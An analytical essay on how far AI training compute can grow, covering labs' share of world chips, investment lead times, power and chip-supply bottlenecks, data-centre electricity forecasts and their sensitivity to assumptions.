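AI laboratories can grow faster than the chip industry for a while by taking chips from other users. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together probably used 15% to 20% of the AI chips running worldwide, according to Epoch AI. Adding xAI brings the share to between 20% and 30%. The rest went to other AI developers, cloud customers, and uses such as choosing posts and ads on Facebook and Instagram.

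OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI uses these rates in an example where two developers start with a combined 20% of the total. Their share rises by a third each year, so they would have every chip in the world after 5.6 years. That is impossible in practice, so their growth must slow before then.

If all the leading laboratories grow this fast, their combined compute will reach the world's total sooner. The median estimates in Epoch AI's September 2026 data add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and xAI. That is 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. If the laboratories' compute grew fourfold a year and the world's threefold, their combined share would reach 100% in 3.3 years, in spring 2029. If the world's total grew only 2.5-fold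 a year, that would take two years.

The first figure may be more realistic for OpenAI and Anthropic than for the others. OpenAI's computing power grew at this pace in both 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's grew almost sixfold in 2025, from 209,000 to 1.19 million H100-equivalents, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's documentation. Growth in computing power at DeepMind and Meta's laboratory is harder to measure because their parent companies also use chips for other purposes.

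AI laboratories were still gaining share of the world's AI compute in 2026. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's supply of chips. Epoch AI reported in November that Anthropic's spending on compute was quadrupling each year and OpenAI's was tripling. Some of that growth may reflect higher prices, since the cost of renting a chip had risen by about 30% by May.

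A laboratory that gets more chips will not necessarily do larger training runs, because it also needs chips to serve its users. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the number of tokens the world's chips could generate was growing by a factor of 3 to 4 a year, while demand for tokens appeared to be growing by a factor of about 10. If that continues, developers will have to give up more revenue for each chip they reserve for training.

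Once the laboratories have taken most of the available share, their compute can grow no faster than the industry's. For it to keep growing fourfold each year, world spending on AI chips and data centres would have to more than double annually, even as the price of a given amount of computing fell. Epoch AI projected that the largest cloud companies would spend $770 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year from $1 trillion would take annual spending to $4 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI thought such growth would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

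Financing is already tighter than it was. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that five large cloud companies were on track to spend more on equipment and buildings in the third quarter of 2026 than the cash from their operations, so they would have to borrow, raise money or use their savings. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic's expansion to argue that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Both can be true, because investors may fund a fast-growing laboratory for several years without being able to double the whole industry's spending each year.

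### Longer lead times

The date formula assumes that compute grows at full speed until it reaches the ceiling, but growth could slow well before then. In an article on investment in AI compute, Epoch AI argued that larger projects take longer to complete, and that investors want to see the returns from one project before they pay for a much larger one.

| What the developer must do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
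|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Greatly expand a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Suppose a developer increases its compute tenfold in each round of investment and waits for one round to finish before starting the next. Compute grows by a factor of 10 a year if the lead time is one year, 3.2 if it is two years, and only 1.7 if it is four and a half years. Growth slows because each decision takes longer to produce a result, even though no resource has run out.

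Epoch AI estimated that lead times grow by about a year for every tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute, though it also considered eight months and four months. At the time, OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2 times a year. It would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030 if lead times did not grow, and around 2035 if they did. An extra year per tenfold increase would by itself explain less than two years of this delay, so most of it depends on how Epoch AI adds up delays over successive projects.

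The slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's spending by late 2026. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute that year, roughly three times as much as in 2025. Developers can start a new project before finishing an earlier one, and they can sometimes build much faster than usual, as xAI did when it built a data centre in 122 days. The argument may be stronger at the next stage, when growth depends on new chip factories.

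Longer lead times affect a laboratory's total compute before they affect its largest run. Epoch AI thought training runs could keep growing fivefold a year for another one to two years after investment slowed, if laboratories used a larger fraction of their chips for training. Laboratories can do this only until the run has all the chips they can spare.

### Why early growth does not reveal the limit

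Forecasters often describe gradual slowing with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped:

compute at time t = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the time when compute reaches half the ceiling. The growth rate at any moment is r × (1 − compute/K). Compute grows at 99% of its initial rate when it is at 1% of the ceiling, and at 50% of that rate when it is at half the ceiling.

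The table compares three paths that all start from Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP and initially grow 4 times a year.

| Years after July 2025 | No ceiling | Ceiling of 2e30 | Ceiling of 2e29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0e27 | 2.0e27 | 2.0e27 |
| 3 | 3.2e28 | 3.1e28 | 2.8e28 |
| 4 | 1.3e29 | 1.2e29 | 7.8e28 |
| 5 | 5.1e29 | 4.1e29 | 1.4e29 |
| 6 | 2.0e30 | 1.0e30 | 1.8e29 |

Although one ceiling is ten times the other, the paths with ceilings of 2e29 and 2e30 differ by less than 1% after one year and by about 14% after three. Estimates of training compute are not accurate enough to detect such a gap. Epoch AI's 90% interval for past growth is 4 to 6 times a year, which compounds to more than a threefold difference over three years. The early part of the curve depends on K and t₀ only in combination, so early data can't distinguish a high ceiling reached late from a low ceiling reached soon.

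The formula for a hard stop is still useful when growth is logistic, but it then gives the date when compute reaches about half the ceiling. For a ceiling of 2e29 and growth of 4 times a year, that date is 4.3 years away, and compute reaches 90% of the ceiling after 5.9 years.

By the time growth has visibly slowed, compute may be within a factor of two or four of the limit. Slower growth can also have other causes. According to Epoch AI, additions to the world's AI computing power grew about sixfold in 2023 and then about 2.5-fold a year, but the 2023 figure reflected a surge in sales after ChatGPT appeared. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to those years could mistake the end of the surge for an approaching ceiling. Epoch AI also found signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may have come from a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia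 had not yet recorded sales of Rubin. To estimate the ceiling, forecasters need evidence about power plants, chip factories and data.

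## What makes the estimates fragile

The ceilings that Epoch AI published in August 2024 are for 2030, so nobody can check them against the outcome yet. But by November 2026 there was enough evidence to check several of the growth rates and intermediate steps behind them.

### The August 2024 estimates two years later

| Estimate made in August 2024 | Comparable evidence by late 2026 | How it stands |
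|---|---|---|
| US power capacity for AI rises from 3 GW in 2023 to about 30 GW in 2030 | 5 to 17 GW in late 2025, depending on the method | On the expected path or well ahead of it |
| Production of AI dies grows 30% to 100% a year | About 85% to 90% a year | Near the top of the range |
| Campuses of 1 to 5 GW are possible by 2030 | About 1.2 GW at the largest operating site | Low end reached |
| Wafers are unlikely to be the main limit on chips | Shortage of 3 nm wafers in 2026 | Missed the shortage |
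| Chips do 28% more work per watt each year | Roughly 40% more each year | Probably too low |
| Largest run that power, chips, data or latency would allow | None | No check possible |

Estimates of electricity differ even on how much capacity exists. By Epoch AI's count, the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports, from customs records, that 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. Multiplying the two gives about 22 GW for the United States, or 17 GW if a fifth of the chips were not yet running. The true figure may be a little lower, because the 72% is a share of computing power, and chips in China use more electricity for the same work.

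Other estimates are much lower. EPRI and Epoch AI put US capacity at about 5 GW in August 2025. That November, Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* forecast that US AI data centres would need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. If the requirement doubles every year, as Ostrovsky reports, that forecast implies 5 to 7.5 GW in late 2025. The chip count is better supported because it starts from reported sales. But even on the lower estimates, AI would reach 30 GW by mid-2028, well before 2030.

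The 2024 chip forecast was for the number of dies of a fixed size, so it should be compared with the area of silicon produced. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If computing power per unit of area grew by a factor of 1.35 a year, as Dean assumed, the area grew about 85% a year. TSMC's packaging capacity grew at a similar rate.

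Counting finished chips would give a very different answer. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, uses a forecast in which US shipments of AI processors rise from 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030. That is growth of 18% a year, below the low end of Epoch AI's range. However, the forecast counts each future high-end processor as equal to Nvidia's B300, which is much more powerful than most of the chips sold in 2024.

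Amazon's New Carlisle site has reached the low end of the campus estimate. But Epoch AI counts buildings less than about 10 km apart as one data centre, whether or not a network connects them, so a 1.2 GW site may be unable to devote all its power to one training run.

The clearest error was in estimating wafer supply. In 2024, Epoch AI calculated that 2 million H100s would use only about 5% of TSMC's 5 nm capacity. It considered it plausible that AI chips would come to dominate the newest processes, as Apple had when it took about 90% of 3 nm production in 2023, but left this case out of its main estimate. Within two years, 3 nm wafers were in short supply.

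The estimated ceilings will be hard to check even in 2030. A training run larger than a ceiling would prove the estimate too low, but a smaller run would prove little, because the developer might have either reached a limit or chosen to stop.

### Compounding growth rates

A forecast for 2030 can depend heavily on which year's growth rate the forecaster extends. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, 14% more than the year before. Their main projection is for growth of 22% in 2025 and 29% in 2026. Extending each of these rates from 2024 to 2030 would give 421, 633 or 885 TWh, so using the 2026 rate instead of the 2024 rate more than doubles the forecast.

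Subtracting other uses from total capacity makes the estimate for AI more sensitive to the assumed growth rate. Smith and colleagues' main projection implies growth of about 22% a year, while Epoch AI assumed 15%. With the faster growth and the same demand from other uses, Epoch AI's method would leave 73 GW for AI in 2030 instead of 34 GW.

### Units that are easy to confuse

Much of the apparent disagreement about AI's electricity use comes from what each figure includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gives more than 10 GW for the chips alone. The 30 GW figure covers whole facilities and uses a multiplier of 2.5, which Epoch AI derived from a data centre with Nvidia's GB200 servers. But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts a facility's total draw at roughly twice that of its chips. A multiplier of 2 would reduce the 30 GW estimate to 24 GW.

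Older figures are confusing in a similar way. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for digital technology, puts US demand from AI data centres at 4.3 GW in 2023, citing Patel and two co-authors. Epoch AI gives 3 GW for North America at the end of 2023, a figure it took from Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis. Cooling and other overheads might explain the difference.

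Rated capacity also differs from average use. Smith and colleagues calculate a server's average power as

average power = operating power × utilisation + idle power × (1 − utilisation)

Suppose a server is rated at 10 kW and draws that much when working. If its utilisation is 20% and it draws 20% of its rating when idle, it averages 3.6 kW. If both percentages are 30%, it averages 5.1 kW, 42% more, with no change in the equipment.

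Nobody has good measurements of either percentage for servers that run AI models for users. Some industry experts told the Berkeley researchers that idle power could be as high as 50% of rated power, because operators keep servers ready to respond quickly. A hardware architect at a large chipmaker supported 20%.

Smith and colleagues' main projection for 2030 is 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW. They assume that data centres use about half the grid capacity they request, so the same projection corresponds to 148 GW of grid connections. Someone who compared the 148 GW with another forecaster's average would think the forecasts differed by a factor of two, even if both projected the same consumption.

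Chip counts and computing power can also grow at different rates. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power of those shipments doubled. Even computing power is an imperfect measure of useful work. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power at 8-bit precision grew 2.6 times.

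### The changing order of bottlenecks

The input that analysts consider scarcest has changed several times since 2024.

| Period | Scarcest input in chip production |
|---|---|
| Late 2024 to early 2025 | Advanced packaging |
| Rest of 2025 | High-bandwidth memory |
| Early 2026 | 3 nm logic wafers, with memory also short |
| 2028 or 2029 (forecast) | EUV machines |

The first two judgements come from Epoch AI, the third from Chiam and colleagues, and the last from Patel's EUV calculation. Chiam and colleagues also name data-centre power as an earlier constraint. Each time suppliers expand the scarcest input, the next-lowest ceiling becomes the limit.

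A model can leave out a constraint. In 2024, Epoch AI projected wafer capacity from the past relationship between TSMC's capital spending and its production. Spending had grown 15% a year and wafer capacity 8%, so spending growth of 50% implied capacity growth of about 27%. The calculation did not include cleanroom space, and a shortage of it held back 3 nm production in 2026.

A reported bottleneck usually means that buyers want more than suppliers can deliver at current prices, not that supply has reached a ceiling. Chip sales, measured in computing power, kept growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year through the shortages of packaging and memory. The wafer shortage of 2026 therefore does not disprove the 2024 judgement that power would be the first limit on the largest training runs of 2030, though it shows how hard it is to predict the order in which limits will take effect several years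 ahead.

### Computing power per watt

As chips improve, a given power supply can support more computation. The 2024 study assumed that computation per watt would rise 28% a year, while Epoch AI now reports roughly 40%.

Data on individual sites support the faster rate. Epoch AI reports that computing capacity at the largest sites has doubled every seven months and power every ten, which implies that computing per watt has risen about 43% a year.

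If energy efficiency grows 28% a year, it rises 4.4-fold over six years. At 40% a year it rises 7.5-fold, so the same electricity would support training runs 1.7 times as large. The faster rate may not last, since the site records cover only about two years and the gain from Nvidia's H100 to its GB200 was closer to the older 28% rate.

Better energy efficiency raises the electricity ceiling on compute without increasing the number of chips, so chips can become the binding constraint even if the power supply has not changed.

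### Political decisions and pauses

Supply models usually assume that current laws and policies will continue. Smith and colleagues say they do not model changes in regulation, supply chains or grid power availability because doing so would require speculating beyond the data.

Export controls have already changed the supply of memory. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers in December 2024. The United States then restricted sales to China, and Epoch AI attributes the rise in American companies' share of HBM partly to the loss of Chinese demand. The restrictions lowered the ceiling on chip production in China and left more memory for American designers.

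Local rules can change the electricity supply. Quartz (2026) reports that in November 2025 Virginia's regulator approved a new rate class that requires large electricity users to pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for. A developer that reserves 1,000 MW and uses 500 MW would still pay for 850 MW. This should discourage the speculative requests that lengthen grid queues, but it also makes reserving power early riskier.

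Policy can also turn out less restrictive than forecasters fear. In 2024, Epoch AI noted that a US goal of carbon-free electricity by 2035, along with climate pledges from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, might limit the use of gas. Instead, the nonrenewable share of data centres' energy rose from roughly 60% in 2020 to 65% in 2026, according to Ostrovsky. The models also leave out the risk of war. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow the expansion of AI computing but would probably not derail it.

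Developers may also choose to pause training, for example over safety concerns. Suppose the largest runs grow fourfold each year, and every leading developer pauses for six months and then resumes at the same growth rate. At any later date, the largest run would be half the size it would have been without the pause. Power plants and chip factories already under construction would still raise the ceilings during the pause, so runs would reach them later. A forecaster who did not know about the pause could mistake it for a shortage.

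### Agreement between reports with shared sources

Several reports that reach similar conclusions may be repeating one estimate. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2026 and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* both draw on Epoch AI's work on how far training can scale, so if the same limits appear in all three, they are still one estimate.

Some of the links between sources are less obvious. Europe 2031's compute forecast relies on the AI Futures Project, Patel and Epoch AI's data. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a joint study by EPRI and Epoch AI, so it is not a separate source for US AI capacity. Epoch AI's 2024 study had already cited an EPRI scenario to support its growth rate for data-centre power.

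A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n estimates are equally uncertain and their errors have a correlation of ρ, their average is only as precise as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent estimates. Five reports with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. Nobody has measured the correlation between compute forecasts, so 0.8 is only an illustration, but reports that copy the same input share all of the error in that input.

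Epoch AI can estimate a site's power from satellite images of its cooling equipment, without relying on chipmakers' accounts. Adding up these estimates could provide a check on the count of chips sold, although the site data leave out many smaller data centres. The comparison would also have to account for chips that companies have bought but not yet put into service, which may take months.

### The record of data-centre electricity forecasts

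Data-centre electricity use is one of the best-studied inputs to a compute ceiling. Historical estimates broadly agree that US use rose from 60–80 TWh around 2017 to 150–200 TWh by 2023, but forecasts for 2030 differ much more. In 2024, Epoch AI cited a Goldman Sachs projection of 400 TWh. Smith and colleagues report an early 2025 projection of about 430 TWh from the International Energy Agency and a 2026 range of about 390–800 TWh from EPRI.

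Smith and colleagues' main projection of 649 TWh is 1.5 times the agency's, although the two methods are broadly the same. They attribute the gap to different assumptions about shipments of servers and AI processors.

The Berkeley researchers have also revised their 2024 report, which projected that data centres would use 6.7% to 12% of US electricity by 2028. Their new main projection for that year, 464 TWh, is in the middle of the old range, which makes the earlier forecast look accurate.

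The inputs changed far more than the total. The researchers halved their assumption for how intensively servers work when answering users, from 40% to 20%. They added Google's, Amazon's and Meta's own chips, which the earlier report had left out. The forecast of all servers shipped in 2028 rose by 20%, while forecasts of AI processors shipped in 2030 fell by as much as half. Revenue forecasts for those processors rose because buyers were choosing fewer but more powerful ones. Some of these changes offset each other, so a stable total is weak evidence that the individual inputs are right.

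Estimates for past years are also uncertain. The new estimate for 2024 is at the low end of the earlier report's range, mainly because market analysts lowered their counts of chips shipped in 2023 and 2024. An AI forecast that started from the old figures would have compounded their error.

### Sensitivity tests

A sensitivity test changes one assumption at a time to see how much the result moves. The Berkeley researchers' 2024 report combined all its uncertainties into one range, so readers could not tell which ones mattered. Their new report tests four changes separately.

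| Change to the main projection | US data-centre use in 2030 | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 649 TWh | – |
| 15% fewer AI processors | 578 TWh | −11% |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 TWh | +2% |
| AI chips last 4 years, not 5 | 590 TWh | −9% |
| Higher idle power and utilisation | 782 TWh | +21% |

Combining the lowest and highest values of every input gives a range of 521 to 843 TWh. If the four changes were independent and equally extreme, adding their squared widths would give a narrower range of about 560 to 780 TWh.

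The test varied processor shipments by only 15%, but successive editions of the forecast it used had changed the 2030 figure by up to half. Part of that revision reflected larger chips, so electricity use would not also have halved. Still, the International Energy Agency's figure of 430 TWh lies outside even the combined range.

Readers can apply the same kind of test by hand to Epoch AI's power estimate. The table starts from 34 GW, the power left for AI in 2030 using unrounded central figures. That would allow a distributed run of about 1.8e29 FLOP.

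| Input | Central value | Alternative | Largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of all data-centre capacity | 15% a year | 10% or 30% | 7e28 or 7e29 FLOP |
| Growth of other uses | 8% a year | 11% | 1.3e29 FLOP |
| Share for one run | 26% | 10% or 40% | 7e28 or 2.8e29 FLOP |
| Length of run | 4.2 months | 2 or 9 months | 9e28 or 3.9e29 FLOP |
| Gain in work per watt | 28% a year | 40% | 3.1e29 FLOP |

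The estimate depends most on growth in total capacity, so better evidence on construction would narrow the range more than better evidence on chip efficiency. But testing inputs separately can miss how they interact. If total capacity grows by 10%, the run shrinks to 36% of its central size, and if other uses grow by 11%, it shrinks to 69%. Multiplying the two effects gives a run of about 4.5e28 FLOP. If both happened together, however, AI would have less than 2 GW, and the run would be 9e27 FLOP, a fifth of that estimate.

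### Published inputs, dated revisions and wider tails

Publishing the inputs lets other people find mistakes and replace assumptions they doubt. Epoch AI documents its chip estimates and gives 90% intervals for many of them, most of which span about a factor of two. The Berkeley model is harder to reproduce because outsiders would need access to shipment data from commercial research firms. But other forecasters can copy published numbers, which adds to the false agreement.

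Dated revisions let readers check earlier forecasts against later estimates. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that xAI's Colossus 2 would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. A later Epoch AI dataset put it at 1.1 million from July 2026. If Epoch AI had overwritten the first figure, nobody could learn from the difference. Forecasters should keep the old figure and say whether the change came from new events, corrected data or a new definition.

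An estimate's range can be too narrow because of errors that its model leaves out. Epoch AI's estimate of usable text rose about 30-fold between two versions of the same paper, far beyond the first version's range. Wider tails allow for such errors, and one way to add them is to combine the model's distribution, weighted at 80%, with one twice as wide, weighted at 20%.

This would widen the 80% interval for the power ceiling from 100-fold (2e28 to 2e30 FLOP) to about 210-fold. The chance that the true ceiling is below 2e27, a hundredth of the central estimate, would rise from about 0.5% to 2.4%. The weights are a judgement, and a forecaster could widen a range until no result would count against it. Publishing many intervals and checking how often they contain the outcome would discourage this.

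### Whether a wide range can guide a plan

A very wide range is useless for some decisions. An electricity company choosing the size of one substation, for example, can learn almost nothing from a national range of 2 to 45 GW for a single training run. It needs local construction plans and a forecast for the next few years.

For other decisions, even the low end of a range is useful. In Smith and colleagues' lowest scenario, US data centres use 521 TWh of electricity in 2030, 2.7 times as much as in 2024. A grid operator that accepts this range can begin the projects this growth would require and prepare sites and permits for more. From a single forecast of 649 TWh, the operator could not tell which projects were needed in every scenario.

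The operator can then watch which end of the range looks more likely. Under the main projection, use grows by an average of about 21% a year after 2026. If growth stayed at the 29% projected for 2026, use would reach about 840 TWh in 2030, near the top of the range. The operator could see the difference in the figures for 2027 and 2028, in time to build gas or solar plants but probably too late to start a transmission line that takes ten years.
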